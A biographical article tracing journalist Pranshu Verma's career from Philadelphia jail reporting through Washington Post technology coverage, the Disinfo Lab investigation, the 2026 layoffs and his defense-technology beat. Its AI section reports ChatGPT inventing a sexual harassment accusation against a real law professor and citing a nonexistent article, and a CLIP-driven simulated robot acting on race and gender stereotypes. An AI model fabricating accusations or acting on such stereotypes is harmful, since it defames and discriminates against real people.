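# Pranshu Verma: career path to technology reporting at the Washington Post

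## Education and early jobs, from the hiring notices

Pranshu Verma is an American journalist who covers defense technology for the Washington Post, including the military use of AI, drones and other new technology and the companies that sell it. The Post gave him this beat in August 2026 (Roush, 2026, *Washington Post taps Verma to cover defense tech*). He had joined the paper in March 2022 as a technology reporter, and AI became one of his main subjects. Before entering journalism, he took a degree in finance and worked for a city government. His early stories covered jails, sanctions and Boston startups.

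The dates and job titles for Verma's education and early career come mostly from hiring notices, which are memos from editors to their staff or short trade-press items that announce an appointment and usually summarize the new colleague's career. Chris Roush, a former business reporter and journalism dean, has published three about Verma on the trade site Talking Biz News. The most detailed is a memo that five Post editors sent on February 28, 2022, which Roush (2022) reproduced in *Washington Posts hires Verma to cover innovations*.

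Hiring notices are good evidence of a job's title and start date, but poor evidence of why someone took the job or how well he did it, because the editors who write them have just made the hire and want to present it well. The three notices are also not all independent, since the 2026 item describes Verma's work at the New York Times and the Boston Globe in nearly the same words as the 2022 memo. Published stories that name him in a byline or a credit at the end are a better check.

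### Finance, city hall and Columbia

Verma was born in India and moved with his family to Newark, Delaware, according to the Post memo. He earned a bachelor's degree in finance in 2009 from the University of Delaware, also in Newark. He began his career in local government, helping manage the AmeriCorps programs of the Philadelphia mayor's office. AmeriCorps is a federal program that places people in community service work.

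In one sentence of a welcome note, the Post's editors attributed Verma's change of career to his family, writing that his father had been a journalist in India and that Verma "soon found himself tugged in that direction." This is the editors' account of his motive, and it is limited evidence of why he changed careers.

"Soon" also doesn't fit the dates well. Verma finished his master's in journalism at Columbia University in 2019, ten years after his finance degree, and the memo gives no dates for anything in between. The editors call the city job the start of his career, so it presumably came early in that decade, but they don't give his title. No year from 2010 through 2018 therefore has a documented employer, although he must have spent the last part of that period studying at Columbia. *Who Is Pranshu Verma, Washington Post New Delhi Bureau Chief*, a later profile by the Indian broadcaster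 NDTV, also skips these years, going straight from his two degrees to his first newsroom.

Columbia Journalism School lists Verma as a 2019 graduate of its Master of Science program with the Stabile specialization in investigative reporting, training he used almost immediately. The hiring notices don't mention the specialization.

### The Philadelphia jail story

Verma joined the Philadelphia Inquirer in 2019 on a reporting fellowship, a fixed-term job usually given to early-career journalists. The Lenfest Institute, a Philadelphia organization that supports local news, had launched the program the year before, placing six journalists of color at the paper for two years each. Verma was the program's first investigative fellow. He stayed less than two years, since he had a byline in the New York Times by July 2020.

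His best-documented work there is *Each night, Philly jails release scores of inmates without returning their IDs*, which The Philadelphia Inquirer published on August 12, 2019. Philadelphia's jails kept prisoners' belongings in cashier's offices, which closed in the afternoon or evening and stayed shut on weekends. But the prisons department released people whenever their paperwork cleared, day or night. Anyone released while the offices were closed left without identification, cash or phone, and had to come back for them hours or even days later.

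The Inquirer obtained release data for April 2017 to April 2018 and found that 73% of people released, more than 16,000, left after the cashier's office had closed. At Curran-Fromhold, the largest jail, 57% left after closing even though the office was open 12 hours a day. At two jails where the office closed at 2 or 3 p.m., 90% did. About 1,100 people got out so late that no bus or train was running from the prisons. The department had a policy against releasing women after 1 a.m., but 273 women left the women's jail between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m. in one year.

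Verma reported individual cases alongside the figures. Barry Garrett, 61, who had a heart condition, left jail at about 10:30 p.m. with two transit tokens while his $80 stayed locked in the cashier's office. He had meant to go directly to a hospital but took a bus home. A department spokesperson replied that the city could not legally hold anyone past a court-ordered release. Legal experts agreed, but the head of the Pennsylvania Prison Society pointed out that the city could open the cashier's office. New York's Rikers Island had returned belongings around the clock since 2015. The Philadelphia department said it was not considering longer hours.

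The prisons department changed its position within hours of publication. Prisons Commissioner Blanche Carney first extended the hours to 7 p.m. at four of the five jails. The Inquirer calculated that this would have cut the number of people leaving without their valuables by only 1%. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *After Inquirer probe, Philly jails will release prisoners earlier* (2019) describes the fuller reform that followed two weeks later. Everyone would get their property at the jail they were leaving, at any hour. Staff would drive those owed cash to Curran-Fromhold to collect it, and would check for new release papers every 15 minutes so that discharges could start sooner. The department still could not promise to release everyone by 9 p.m., because people sometimes post bail late at night.

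The Post editors later wrote that this coverage "prompted immediate reform." The claim holds up, because Carney announced the new procedures in a letter to the editor of the Inquirer, which leaves little doubt that she was responding to the coverage. The editors were less precise when they described the finding as thousands of prisoners released "late at night." The 73% covers everyone who left after closing time, which could be mid-afternoon at two of the jails.

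Ann Jacobs, who directed a prisoner reentry institute at John Jay College, warned at the time that such reforms last only while somebody is watching. Verma took the same view in a video about the investigation, which the Lenfest Institute quoted: "It's our job as watchdogs to keep that pressure on."

Roush's notice of his hiring two jobs later, *Boston Globe hires Verma to cover tech*, omits the jail story and describes his work in Philadelphia as "covering New Jersey politics." The two accounts are compatible because, according to NDTV, he was an investigative fellow first and then a general reporting fellow.

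### Sanctions and internet freedom in Washington

In 2020 the New York Times picked Verma for its one-year 2020-21 fellowship and placed him in its Washington bureau as the David Rosenbaum fellow. He helped cover the State Department, the Transportation Department and economic sanctions. The Post memo describes his coverage somewhat differently, listing diplomacy and internet freedom, profiles of people under Trump administration sanctions, and "attempts to defund a prominent global internet access group."

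The group the Post editors left unnamed was the Open Technology Fund, a nonprofit that uses federal money to support tools for getting around censorship and surveillance, including the encrypted messaging app Signal and the anonymous browser Tor. The New York Times reported in December 2020 that a Trump appointee was trying to cut off the fund's money, and a line at the end of the story identifies Verma as the reporter. The headline, preserved in the Benton Institute's summary, uses the phrase "Global Internet Access Group," which is almost exactly the Post editors' wording.

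He had been covering the subject since the summer. Verma and Wong (2020), in *New Trump appointee puts global internet freedom at risk, critics say*, described how Michael Pack took over the U.S. Agency for Global Media, which oversees the fund, and within about a week fired the fund's chief executive and dismissed its board. (A syndicated copy is available on the Bangladeshi site bdnews24.) Verma and his Times colleague Edward Wong traced the pressure on the fund to a lobbying campaign led by the former Reagan official Michael Horowitz and the human rights advocate Katrina Lantos Swett. The two wanted federal money to go to Ultrasurf, a program for getting past China's internet censorship that was developed by a member of Falun Gong, the spiritual movement that the Chinese government persecutes.

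Much of the dispute was technical. The fund backed open-source software, whose code any programmer can inspect for flaws or hidden tracking. Ultrasurf was closed source, so users in China or Iran had to trust that it was safe. Swett told the reporters that "we don't get hung up on those things," while several security specialists said that closed code put those users in danger. Government records partly supported the specialists. Ultrasurf had received at least $8.4 million in federal money since 2013, and lost its funding in 2017 after an internal analysis found that cancelling the program had not affected Chinese users' access to news sites such as Voice of America Mandarin. No outside party had verified the company's estimate of more than 6 million users.

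By December Pack was seeking to bar the fund from federal money for three years. He argued that it lacked proper authorization from Congress and had failed to disclose whether it paid its board. Its acting chief executive called the charges baseless. The fund had 30 days to appeal, and Pack would oversee the process. A final decision was due on January 19, 2021, the day before Joe Biden took office. Fund officials said they had enough money to keep their ten employees until June. In November, Pack had given Ultrasurf's parent company a contract worth nearly $1.8 million.

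In these stories, Verma was writing about technology before any newspaper had made it his beat. The Times described his subjects as diplomacy and transportation policy. The fight over the fund was a story about a federal agency, but to report it he had to explain source code, censorship tools and who pays for them. The Post editors, who were hiring for a technology team, described "internet freedom" as one of his two main subjects at the Times, though the earlier Globe notice does not mention it.

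His sanctions reporting was closer to ordinary diplomatic coverage. Verma (2020) interviewed Fatou Bensouda, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, for *Trump's Sanctions on International Court May Do Little Beyond Alienating Allies*. The Trump administration had sanctioned her over an inquiry into possible war crimes by American forces in Afghanistan. She told him that her account at the United Nations Federal Credit Union had been frozen, and that relatives who were not targets of the sanctions had also temporarily lost access to their assets.

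Verma placed her case in the context of the Trump administration's wider use of sanctions. A law firm counted over 3,700 by October 2020, compared with slightly over 2,000 in Barack Obama's first term. Critics told him that the policy had achieved little in Iran, Syria or Venezuela and had angered allies. He also reported that human rights scholars credited the administration with penalizing a number of serious abusers, and that one advocacy group counted 214 people and entities from 27 countries.

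### A technology beat in Boston

Verma joined the Boston Globe as a technology reporter in June 2021, his first job assigned to cover technology. He covered Boston's startups and was founding co-anchor of Innovation Beat, a technology newsletter the Globe launched that fall.

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology's list of press coverage of its people and companies includes two of Verma's Globe stories. One, according to MIT News, was about Boston-area founders working on climate change, several of them from MIT. The other was about Biobot Analytics, an MIT startup that measured Covid-19 in sewage. Verma explained that health officials wanted the data because they could use it to tell whether a rise in cases was real or only the result of more testing, and to get a few days' warning of new patients. Both stories fit the Post memo, in which the editors credited him with covering startups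 in climate, health technology and cybersecurity.

The editors also wrote that he "dug into the tech industry's slow progress on racial equality." The most likely match is The Boston Globe's *Nothing actually changes* (August 2021), which revisited the promises Boston technology companies made after the police killing of George Floyd. HubSpot, a marketing software firm, had declared that it stood with the Black community, and the furniture retailer Wayfair had posted a black box on Instagram. More than a year later, some companies had hired more workers of color or set measurable goals, but the workers' view quoted in the headline was much less hopeful. The Boston.com version credits a photographer but no writer, so the attribution to Verma is probable, based on the subject and date.

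### Hired to cover "innovations"

He spent less than a year at the Globe. In a memo dated February 28, 2022, the Post announced that he would join its technology team "to cover innovations," starting on March 14. Five people signed the memo, including business editor Lori Montgomery and technology editor Christina Passariello. He was to stay in Boston at first and move to Washington in the spring of 2023, but NDTV's profile describes him as based in Washington from the start.

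The editors did not define "innovations" or mention AI, either as part of the new job or among the subjects he had already covered. "Innovations" is broad enough that they may have expected some AI stories from him, but nothing in the memo suggests that the Post hired him for that purpose. The examples they praised were climate, cybersecurity and health.

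## How AI became a main subject, from the published stories

Verma wrote about AI within about two weeks of joining the Post, but in 2022 it was one of several subjects he covered in his job reporting on "innovations." In 2023 and 2024 he wrote about it repeatedly, usually reporting on people it had harmed or might harm.

### A mixed first year

Verma's *The military wants AI to replace human decision-making in battle* (2022), published in the Washington Post on March 29, covered a new program called In the Moment. The program was run by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which develops experimental technology for the U.S. military. The story opened with the August 2021 suicide bombing at Kabul's airport, which killed 183 people, including 13 American troops. After such an attack, hundreds of people need care, nearby hospitals have little room, and medics may disagree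 about whom to treat first. DARPA wanted algorithms that could make these decisions quickly, and argued that removing human bias might save lives.

The headline's phrase "decision-making in battle" is broader than the program. It could include choosing targets, but the story's example was triage, the sorting of casualties by who needs care first. The word "replace" is easier to defend, because the program would compare algorithms with humans to learn when the military could trust an algorithm to decide. At the launch, program manager Matt Turek described In the Moment mainly as a way to evaluate AI, according to the government news site Executive Gov. Participants would compare an algorithm's choices with a human's in scenarios that have no objectively right answer. Two and a half years later, in DARPA's podcast episode *When Should Machines Decide?* (2024), the agency was still working toward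 algorithms that people would trust to make difficult decisions independently, particularly in battlefield triage.

Other stories from that year were further from AI. In May Verma wrote about people addicted to trading cryptocurrency, and in November about the technology used at the soccer World Cup. Between those two stories, Verma wrote one about racist and sexist robots, which is unusually easy to check because the researchers published their full results.

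### The robot study

Hundt, Agnew and colleagues (2022), in *Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes*, tested whether a robot would act on stereotypes about race and gender. They used an existing method for controlling a robot arm, which its developers had already run in simulation and on real hardware. The method relies on CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images to text by converting each into a list of numbers and measuring how similar the lists are. OpenAI trained CLIP on captioned images from the internet, so it also learned the associations that people make in captions.

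The researchers gave the simulated arm a set of blocks with faces on them. They used 597 passport-style photos from the Chicago Face Database, whose subjects had recorded their own race and sex. Each trial began with two blocks, showing people from different groups, and a command in the form "pack the doctor block in the brown box." Some of the 62 commands named a job, a color or a religion, and others used a slur or words such as "criminal" and "beautiful." The robot could make up to three moves. The team ran all 1.3 million trials in a physics simulator.

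A photo of a face doesn't show whether someone is a doctor or a criminal, so the researchers counted it as a success when the robot refused to act on a command that required such a judgment. The robot refused in only 33% of trials, and the researchers noted that a robot with its emergency stop pressed would have scored 100%.

The strongest finding is that the robot picked some groups more often than others. Across all commands, it put men's blocks in the box about 50% of the time and women's about 40%. The researchers compared eight groups defined by race and sex and found a statistically significant difference in 27 of the 28 pairs. The largest gap, almost 12 percentage points, was between Asian men and Black women, whom the robot picked least.

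The evidence for particular stereotypes is weaker. For each command, Hundt and colleagues set the rate for White men at 100 and scaled the other groups to match. These are some of their results, rounded:

| Group | "block" | "criminal block" | "homemaker block" | "janitor block" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Black men | 97 | 106 | 99 | 95 |
| Latino men | 99 | 99 | 104 | 104 |
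| Black women | 80 | 81 | 100 | 71 |
| Latina women | 87 | 81 | 97 | 66 |

The "criminal" figure for Black men has a margin of error of about 18 points, so it could easily be chance. The "homemaker" result is more reliable. The robot usually passed over Black women, but it picked them as often as White men for "homemaker", a change the researchers found highly significant.

Verma's story ran in the Post on July 16, 2022, and the South African outlet Personal Finance republished it with permission. He correctly reported the main point, that a robot can inherit bias from the AI model inside it. He also reported that the robots should not have responded to these commands, and that the researchers could not test nonbinary faces with the photo set they used.

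Several details in Verma's story are wrong or doubtful. He wrote that the robots were "sorting through billions of images" to respond, but the robot was choosing between two blocks, and the images had been used earlier to train CLIP. He also wrote that the researchers had trained the robots on CLIP, but they had tested a finished system.

His figures don't match the paper's table either. He reported that the robots chose Black men as "criminals" 9% more often than White men, and Latino men as "janitors" 6% more often. In the table, those gaps are about 6% and 4%, both within the margin of error. He also wrote that the robots picked Black and Latina women as "homemakers" more often than White men, but in the table Black women are level with White men and Latina women are slightly below. The increase was in the women's rate compared with the neutral command. Some of the confusion starts with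 the researchers, who listed the "criminal" result among the "toxic stereotypes" the robot had learned and showed only in a chart and a table that it wasn't statistically significant.

Verma quoted five people, including Andrew Hundt of Georgia Tech and Vicky Zeng of Johns Hopkins, who co-wrote the study. Hundt imagined a warehouse robot that favored products with men or White people on the packaging. Zeng imagined a child asking a robot for a "beautiful" doll and getting a White one. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's head of policy research, acknowledged that "there's a lot of work to be done" and said CLIP would need a more thorough analysis before anyone used it in a product.

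The two outside experts were Abeba Birhane of the Mozilla Foundation and Zac Stewart Rogers, a supply chain professor at Colorado State University. Birhane warned that people tend to see robots as neutral, so the harm could go unnoticed for a long time. She was less independent than she appeared in the story, because Hundt and colleagues thanked her for advice on very early plans for the research and relied on her earlier audit of CLIP. Rogers gave the most measured assessment, saying that biased robots were not yet a big problem, given how companies used them, but could become one within a decade. Because Birhane had ties to the research and Rogers specializes in supply chains, the story has no independent expert on the experiment itself.

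The Post's headline was "These robots were trained on AI. They became racist and sexist." Most readers would picture physical machines. Verma called them "virtual robots" in his second paragraph but never explained that the whole experiment took place in a simulator. The researchers justified generalizing from it by arguing that safety engineers normally treat a failure in simulation as a failure of the real system until someone fixes it. On that view, a physical test would have been irresponsible. That is a good reason not to deploy the system, but the result still came only from simulation. The headline's "became" is also misleading, since the bias was in CLIP before anyone connected it to a robot arm.

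Georgia Tech's press release about its own researchers' work, *Flawed AI Makes Robots Racist, Sexist* (2022), used nearly the same words as the Post. The research team seems to have been content with the coverage, as its web page for *Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes* lists the Post first among selected press. A version of the story also circulated under a worse headline, *Robots became racist after AI training, always chose Black faces as ‘criminals’*, in which "always" is false.

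### The turn in 2023 and 2024

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and ordinary readers were soon using AI at work or worrying about it there. Verma's AI stories in 2022 had covered a military research program and a simulated robot. From early 2023, they were mostly about people who had lost a job, money or their reputation and had reason to think AI was involved.

Verma's stories did not always show a firm link to AI. *AI is starting to pick who gets laid off* opens with former Google employees in an online chatroom, trying to work out how the company had chosen which 12,000 jobs to cut. Some suspected an algorithm, but Google said there was "no algorithm involved." The story also cites a January 2023 survey by the research firm Capterra, in which 98% of human resources leaders said they would rely at least somewhat on software and algorithms to cut labor costs if a recession came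 that year. The survey covered what these leaders expected to do, and "software and algorithms" includes much more than AI. Neither the survey nor the Google case establishes the headline's claim that AI had already started choosing whom to lay off.

In March 2023 Verma reported on scammers who cloned the voice of someone the victim knew, then phoned the victim to ask for money. A cloned voice is a kind of deepfake, which is AI-made audio, image or video that imitates a real person.

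The next month he and his colleague Will Oremus wrote *ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment scandal and named a real law prof* (2023) for The Washington Post, about a false accusation that came from a chatbot rather than a scammer. Eugene Volokh, a law professor in California, had asked ChatGPT for examples of sexual harassment by legal scholars. The answer named Jonathan Turley of George Washington University. According to ChatGPT, Turley had made suggestive comments to a student and tried to touch her on a class trip to Alaska. It cited a March 2018 Post article that did not exist. Turley said there had been no such trip or accusation. He was used to asking editors for corrections but had nobody to ask for this one.

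ABA Journal's *ChatGPT falsely accuses law prof of sexual harassment; is libel suit possible?* reports that ChatGPT also placed Turley at Georgetown, where he did not teach. The journal drew on the Post and on Turley's column in USA Today, so it adds little independent confirmation. By the time the Post published its story, ChatGPT no longer named Turley in response to the same prompt. The reporters then tried the prompt on Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which repeated the accusation.

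*Jonathan Turley Finds A Way To Make ChatGPT All About Him* (2023), from the legal news site Above the Law, was skeptical of the coverage. It linked to the Post story and suggested that some of the alarm came from people who wanted a share of the attention ChatGPT was getting. It also raised the possibility that users had prodded the chatbot into bad answers, and asked whether this was worse than a social media algorithm that turns people against a poll worker. It still called invented claims a serious problem.

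An ethicist's test at Oxford answers part of that objection. Oxford Uehiro Centre's *ChatGPT has a sexual harassment problem* (2023) describes asking ChatGPT similar questions and getting more invented accusations, so Turley's case was not isolated. Several of the accusations were against academics whose only connection to harassment was that they had published on sexual ethics. But the answers changed with the wording of the prompt, and ChatGPT supplied more names each time the tester asked for more. The Post story shows that a chatbot could invent an accusation when someone asked for a list of offenders, but it is weaker evidence of what someone would have found by looking up Turley. That later became hard to test because, according to 404 Media's *Not Just David Mayer*, ChatGPT broke down when users asked about him by name.

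Verma's December 2023 story on fake news sites drew a more direct objection. The story relied on NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites and had counted an increase in AI-written sites from 49 to more than 600 that year. A condensed version, The Washington Post's *Rise of AI fake news created ‘misinformation superspreader’*, explains how such sites work. People run some of them, while others automatically collect text from the web and have a language model rewrite it. Their owners want to influence politics or earn advertising money. NewsGuard found the sites by searching for chatbot error messages that nobody had deleted.

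The journalist Matt Taibbi attacked the story within days in *Fact-Checking NewsGuard* (2023). He objected that the alarming number came from NewsGuard, a company whose business is combating false news and which was then facing two lawsuits over that work. He accused the company of helping to "whip up" a scare while leaving out key details.

Taibbi was right that NewsGuard had a commercial interest, since the page where it publishes its count also promotes its services to AI companies. But the company does have a published standard, and lists a site only if it meets all four criteria. These cover whether AI writes much of the content, whether people supervise it, and whether readers can tell. They don't require the articles to be false, so the count measures automated publishing better than it measures misinformation. A search for leftover error messages also misses sites whose owners remove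 them, and some of the increase may have come from looking harder. The count doesn't show how many people read the sites.

In 2024 Verma covered deepfakes twice more. With Nitasha Tiku, another Post technology reporter, he wrote about women whose faces advertisers had cloned with AI to sell products. He then reported that Islamic State supporters were making propaganda videos with AI-generated news anchors. Late that year he wrote about Arizona data centers, which run AI and other online services, and how they used large amounts of electricity while Navajo families nearby had none.

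### Verma's opinions and his sources' opinions

Almost all of these stories are about harm, but they don't establish that Verma is a critic of AI. In the robot story, the warnings come from Birhane, Rogers and the study's researchers. Verma did accept the study's finding, writing that it "shows" that bias in AI systems can carry over into robots, but accepting one result doesn't imply a general view of the technology. The choice of subjects is also weak evidence, because harm is news and editors help decide what a reporter covers.

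His "watchdogs" remark about the Philadelphia jails was more direct, but it expressed a view about journalism. It fits his later interest in people, such as Turley, who have no obvious way to correct a mistake, and it doesn't show whether he thinks AI is good or bad.

### How much of his work was about AI

AI was clearly a main subject for Verma by the end of 2023. He had covered its use in layoffs, fraud, defamation and fake news within a single year, and he kept returning to it in 2024. Establishing whether it was his single main subject would require a full count of his bylines, because a list of his AI stories leaves out the rest. The timing suggests that the news drove the change at least as much as any personal plan, since ChatGPT had made AI a priority for technology reporters everywhere.

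Verma's work in early 2025 is the best reason not to call him an AI reporter. After Donald Trump returned to office with Elon Musk as an adviser, Verma wrote about Musk and his car company, Tesla. He also reported again on the Open Technology Fund, which he had covered for the Times.

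## India, the 2026 layoff and the move to defense technology

Verma received the most recognition for his reporting on social media propaganda in India. The reporting was unrelated to AI, and he did it from Washington in 2023, while still on the technology team. About a year later, the Post chose him to run its New Delhi bureau.

### The Disinfo Lab investigation

On December 10, 2023, the Post published an investigation of the Disinfo Lab by Verma, Clara Ence Morse and Gerry Shih, then the paper's New Delhi bureau chief. The Disinfo Lab, a New Delhi organization, had been publishing long dossiers on American and other critics of Prime Minister Narendra Modi since 2020. Its 28 reports often alleged a conspiracy against India funded by Pakistani intelligence, the Muslim Brotherhood and the billionaire George Soros. The group called its research "completely unbiased" and did not disclose any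 affiliation. The full text of the investigation is on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page.

The reporters alleged that an Indian intelligence officer, Lt. Col. Dibya Satpathy, set up and ran the Disinfo Lab to research and discredit foreign critics of Modi's government. Their sources said Satpathy had moved from the army to the Research and Analysis Wing (RAW), India's foreign intelligence agency. If the reporters were right, a group that claimed to expose disinformation was running a covert influence campaign whose targets included a member of the U.S. Congress.

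The dossiers mixed accurate research with unsupported claims. The group's researchers used public U.S. lobbying and campaign finance records to draw elaborate charts of who was connected to whom, but some of the connections were very weak. They claimed, for example, that Islamists had influenced a member of the U.S. Commission on International Religious Freedom. Their evidence was that she had once served on a conservative fundraising committee with a lobbyist who later represented Muslim American groups.

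The first major report, in early 2021, was nearly 100 pages about Pieter Friedrich, an activist and journalist in California. It included his employment history and his parents' names, and alleged that he had ties to Sikh separatists and Pakistani intelligence. Police in New Delhi handed it out at a news conference. Pro-government television channels then cited the group's research to accuse Friedrich of helping to mastermind a farmers' protest that had turned violent. Friedrich told the Post that many of the personal details were true, but that the claims about the violence and Pakistani intelligence were invented. He said the attacks had made him fear for his safety.

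A 2023 report on Sunita Viswanath, who founded the New York-based group Hindus for Human Rights, also started from the true claim that another nonprofit she had launched, to help Afghan women refugees, had received money from Soros's foundation. Two months after the report, she attended a meeting in Washington with the Indian opposition leader Rahul Gandhi. Amit Malviya, who ran social media for Modi's Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), posted a Disinfo Lab chart of her links to Soros and called her his "proxy." Users reposted it 7,800 times.

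### How strong the evidence was

The reporters had better evidence of the Disinfo Lab's reach than of who ran it. The Post analyzed nearly 100,000 reposts of the group's material on X and identified the 250 accounts with the most followers. Of these, 140 belonged to influencers or content creators, 61 to journalists, authors and similar public figures, 35 to people who held or had once held BJP posts, and 14 to government or military leaders. The reporters acknowledged that it was unclear whether any of them knew of the group's alleged intelligence ties.

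The material also reached American lawmakers. A congressional staffer said constituents had given a senior congressman a Disinfo Lab report claiming that Islamic charities were sending federal aid to Pakistan to pay for terrorism. The congressman's office forwarded it to law enforcement for review. In California, opponents of a bill against caste discrimination used a presentation to urge lawmakers to read a Disinfo Lab dossier on the bill's main supporters.

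The case against Satpathy came from three people who had worked for the organization or knew how it was set up, including a former employee and a person who had helped form it. They told the Post that until at least 2021 the organization had shared its office with a RAW team that ran information operations about Tibet. The Post did not name them because they feared retaliation from the Indian government.

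Four journalists recalled a national security official who called himself "Shakti" and offered foreign correspondents story ideas and access to officials. They identified him as Satpathy from photographs. Bruno Macaes, a former Portuguese diplomat, had received Pakistani documents from a Telegram account with the same alias and showed the Post screenshots.

This supports the claim that Satpathy approached foreign writers under a false name, but it doesn't connect him to the Disinfo Lab. The landlord, who agreed to be named, confirmed only that the office had operated as Root and Wings Media, a company whose registration records the Post could not find. The central allegation therefore depends on the three anonymous sources, who were well placed to know, but the reporters cited no document that readers could use to check their account.

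The Disinfo Lab denied the allegation, writing in an email to the Post that it was "in no form associated with any govt agency" or with anyone who worked for one. It said that its founders had met in an anti-corruption movement and were worried about disinformation aimed at India, and that it also criticized the ruling party. Swarajya, an Indian magazine, covered the group's public rejection of the story.

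Satpathy did not respond to messages the Post sent through the group and through an intermediary. India's national security adviser, Ajit Doval, did not respond either. Ajayendra Tripathi, the founder of Root and Wings, denied any link to the Disinfo Lab. Three of the prominent people who had reposted its material said they knew nothing about its background.

A month earlier, the Disinfo Lab had also targeted the Post, accusing it of waging psychological warfare against India for the CIA. The reporters disclosed this in the story and called the accusation false. Frontline, another Indian magazine, later summarized the investigation and credited all three reporters, but it relied on the Post's account and did not independently confirm it.

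According to a note at the end of the story, Morse and Verma were in Washington. Verma may therefore have worked mainly on the American side, such as the lobbying and the congressional office, but the note doesn't specify who did what. He shares credit for the investigation, but there is no basis for crediting him personally with identifying Satpathy.

### One series, three honors

The Disinfo Lab story almost certainly belonged to the Post series "Rising India, Toxic Tech." The Pulitzer page lists it among the stories the Post entered for the 2024 international reporting prize, but doesn't use the series title. An unsigned copy of the Post's announcement, *Read The Washington Posts 2024 Pulitzer Prize-winning works*, gives the entry's title as "Rising India, Toxic Tech."

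The other stories in the entry were also about technology and political power in India. Shih reported on the BJP's campaign in Karnataka state, where a former party official said 150,000 workers were spreading messages on WhatsApp. Joseph Menn and Shih described how Facebook's executives in New Delhi had spent a year holding up the removal of a fake network run by an Indian army unit. Others covered government pressure on Twitter to take down posts, and on Apple after it warned journalists and opposition politicians that state-sponsored hackers might have targeted their phones.

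The series received three honors:

| Honor | Result | Recipients named |
|---|---|---|
| Pulitzer Prize for International Reporting, 2024 | Finalist | Staff of the Washington Post |
| Overseas Press Club, Hal Boyle Award, 2023 | Citation for Excellence | Shih, Menn, Verma, Anant Gupta, Karishma Mehrotra and staff |
| Society of Publishers in Asia, technology reporting (global), 2024 | Honorable mention | Staff of the Washington Post |

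NDTV's profile calls Verma a Pulitzer finalist, which overstates an honor that went to the whole staff. Poynter (2024), a journalism institute, also lists the staff as the finalist. Verma co-wrote at least one of the nominated stories, so he can fairly claim a share of the honor. The New York Times won the prize for its coverage of the October 7 attack on Israel and the war in Gaza.

Only the Overseas Press Club of America named Verma. *The Hal Boyle Award 2023* lists him third of five journalists on a runner-up citation for the best newspaper, news service or digital reporting from abroad. The Times won that award too.

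*The SOPA 2024 Awards for Editorial Excellence* (Society of Publishers in Asia, 2024) places the series second to a Reuters investigation of lobbying against Chinese companies over an undersea cable. The judges praised the Post for an "absorbing account" of how social media had deepened political divisions. The series received three honors, this one in a technology category and the other two for international reporting.

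### New Delhi bureau chief

In January 2025 the Post announced that Verma would be its next New Delhi bureau chief. He started in May, according to NDTV, and led coverage of India, Bangladesh, Sri Lanka, Nepal and Bhutan. Shih had held the same job when they worked together on the Disinfo Lab story.

The new job assigned him a region instead of technology. He had some preparation, having covered diplomacy during his year at the Times and helped report on Indian politics from Washington. This experience could plausibly explain why the Post picked him, but that is not documented.

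He continued to write about technology from India, reporting in December 2025 that American technology companies had pledged to invest $67.5 billion in the country. Such pledges often cover several years of planned spending.

### The February 2026 layoffs

Verma had been in the job for about nine months when the Post laid him off on February 4, 2026, in cuts that affected most of its foreign staff. That day, David Bauder of the Associated Press reported in *Jeff Bezos’ mass layoffs at the Washington Post* (2026) that the paper had cut one-third of its staff, eliminating its sports section, books coverage and several foreign bureaus. Bezos, the founder of Amazon, owns the Post.

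News outlets gave slightly different figures, partly because some counted the whole company and others only the newsroom. Al-Monitor (2026), a Middle East news site, cited a New York Times report that the company was laying off about 30% of all employees, including more than 300 of its roughly 800 journalists. That would be at least 37% of the newsroom. ThePrint's *Delhi bureau chief among 300 journalists fired by Washington Post* (2026) put the newsroom cuts at 300 people, or roughly a third.

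Verma announced his layoff on X. He wrote that he was "heartbroken" and "gutted for so many of my talented friends who are also gone." He called his four years at the paper a privilege and serving as New Delhi bureau chief an honor. In the statement as Indian outlets quoted it, he did not criticize Bezos or the editors.

The layoffs were too broad to be evidence about the quality of Verma's work. The Post also laid off the Ukraine bureau chief, the Asia-Pacific editor and the foreign affairs columnist Ishaan Tharoor. Shih, by then Jerusalem bureau chief, lost his job the same day. In a statement quoted in Rediff's *Ishaan Tharoor among 300 staff axed by Washington Post* (2026), he said the cuts had hit everyone else covering the Middle East, along with most Post correspondents in Latin America, Kyiv, Beijing and Delhi.

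Indian journalists worried about how the cuts would affect coverage of their country. In *What the ‘murder’ of Washington Post means for India*, written for the media news site Newslaundry, Usmani (2026) said the cuts had almost ended the Post's presence in South Asia, leaving India with one less outside observer.

### The return and the new beat

Six months later, Verma was back at the Post. On August 19, 2026, Roush reported that the paper had named him to cover defense technology. The notice includes no comment from Verma or his editors about the choice.

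It also leaves out the layoff. Roush wrote that Verma "has been the New Delhi bureau chief for the Post for the past year." Taken literally, that would mean he kept the job after February, but Verma's own announcement is better evidence that he lost it. Usmani described the layoff as the termination of his contract. Either the Post rehired him between February and August, or it withdrew the termination before it took effect. The notice doesn't show which happened, and the date of his return is unknown.

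In a job advertisement titled *Defense Technology Reporter*, The Washington Post sought someone to cover "the deepening ties between the Pentagon and Silicon Valley," a subject that combines national security, technology and business. The reporter would examine how federal agencies, including the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security, were changing their operations through partnerships with private companies. The advertisement doesn't mention Verma and may not be for the vacancy he filled.

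Military technology is now Verma's regular assignment. He had also covered it in his first month at the Post, when he wrote a story about DARPA's plans for AI in battlefield triage as part of a broader technology job.

His work on the new beat is not yet well documented. A Post story about weapons stockpiles, dated July 30, 2026, has circulated without a byline. Its subject fits the beat, but it appeared almost three weeks before the notice of his appointment, and there is no confirmation that he wrote it.
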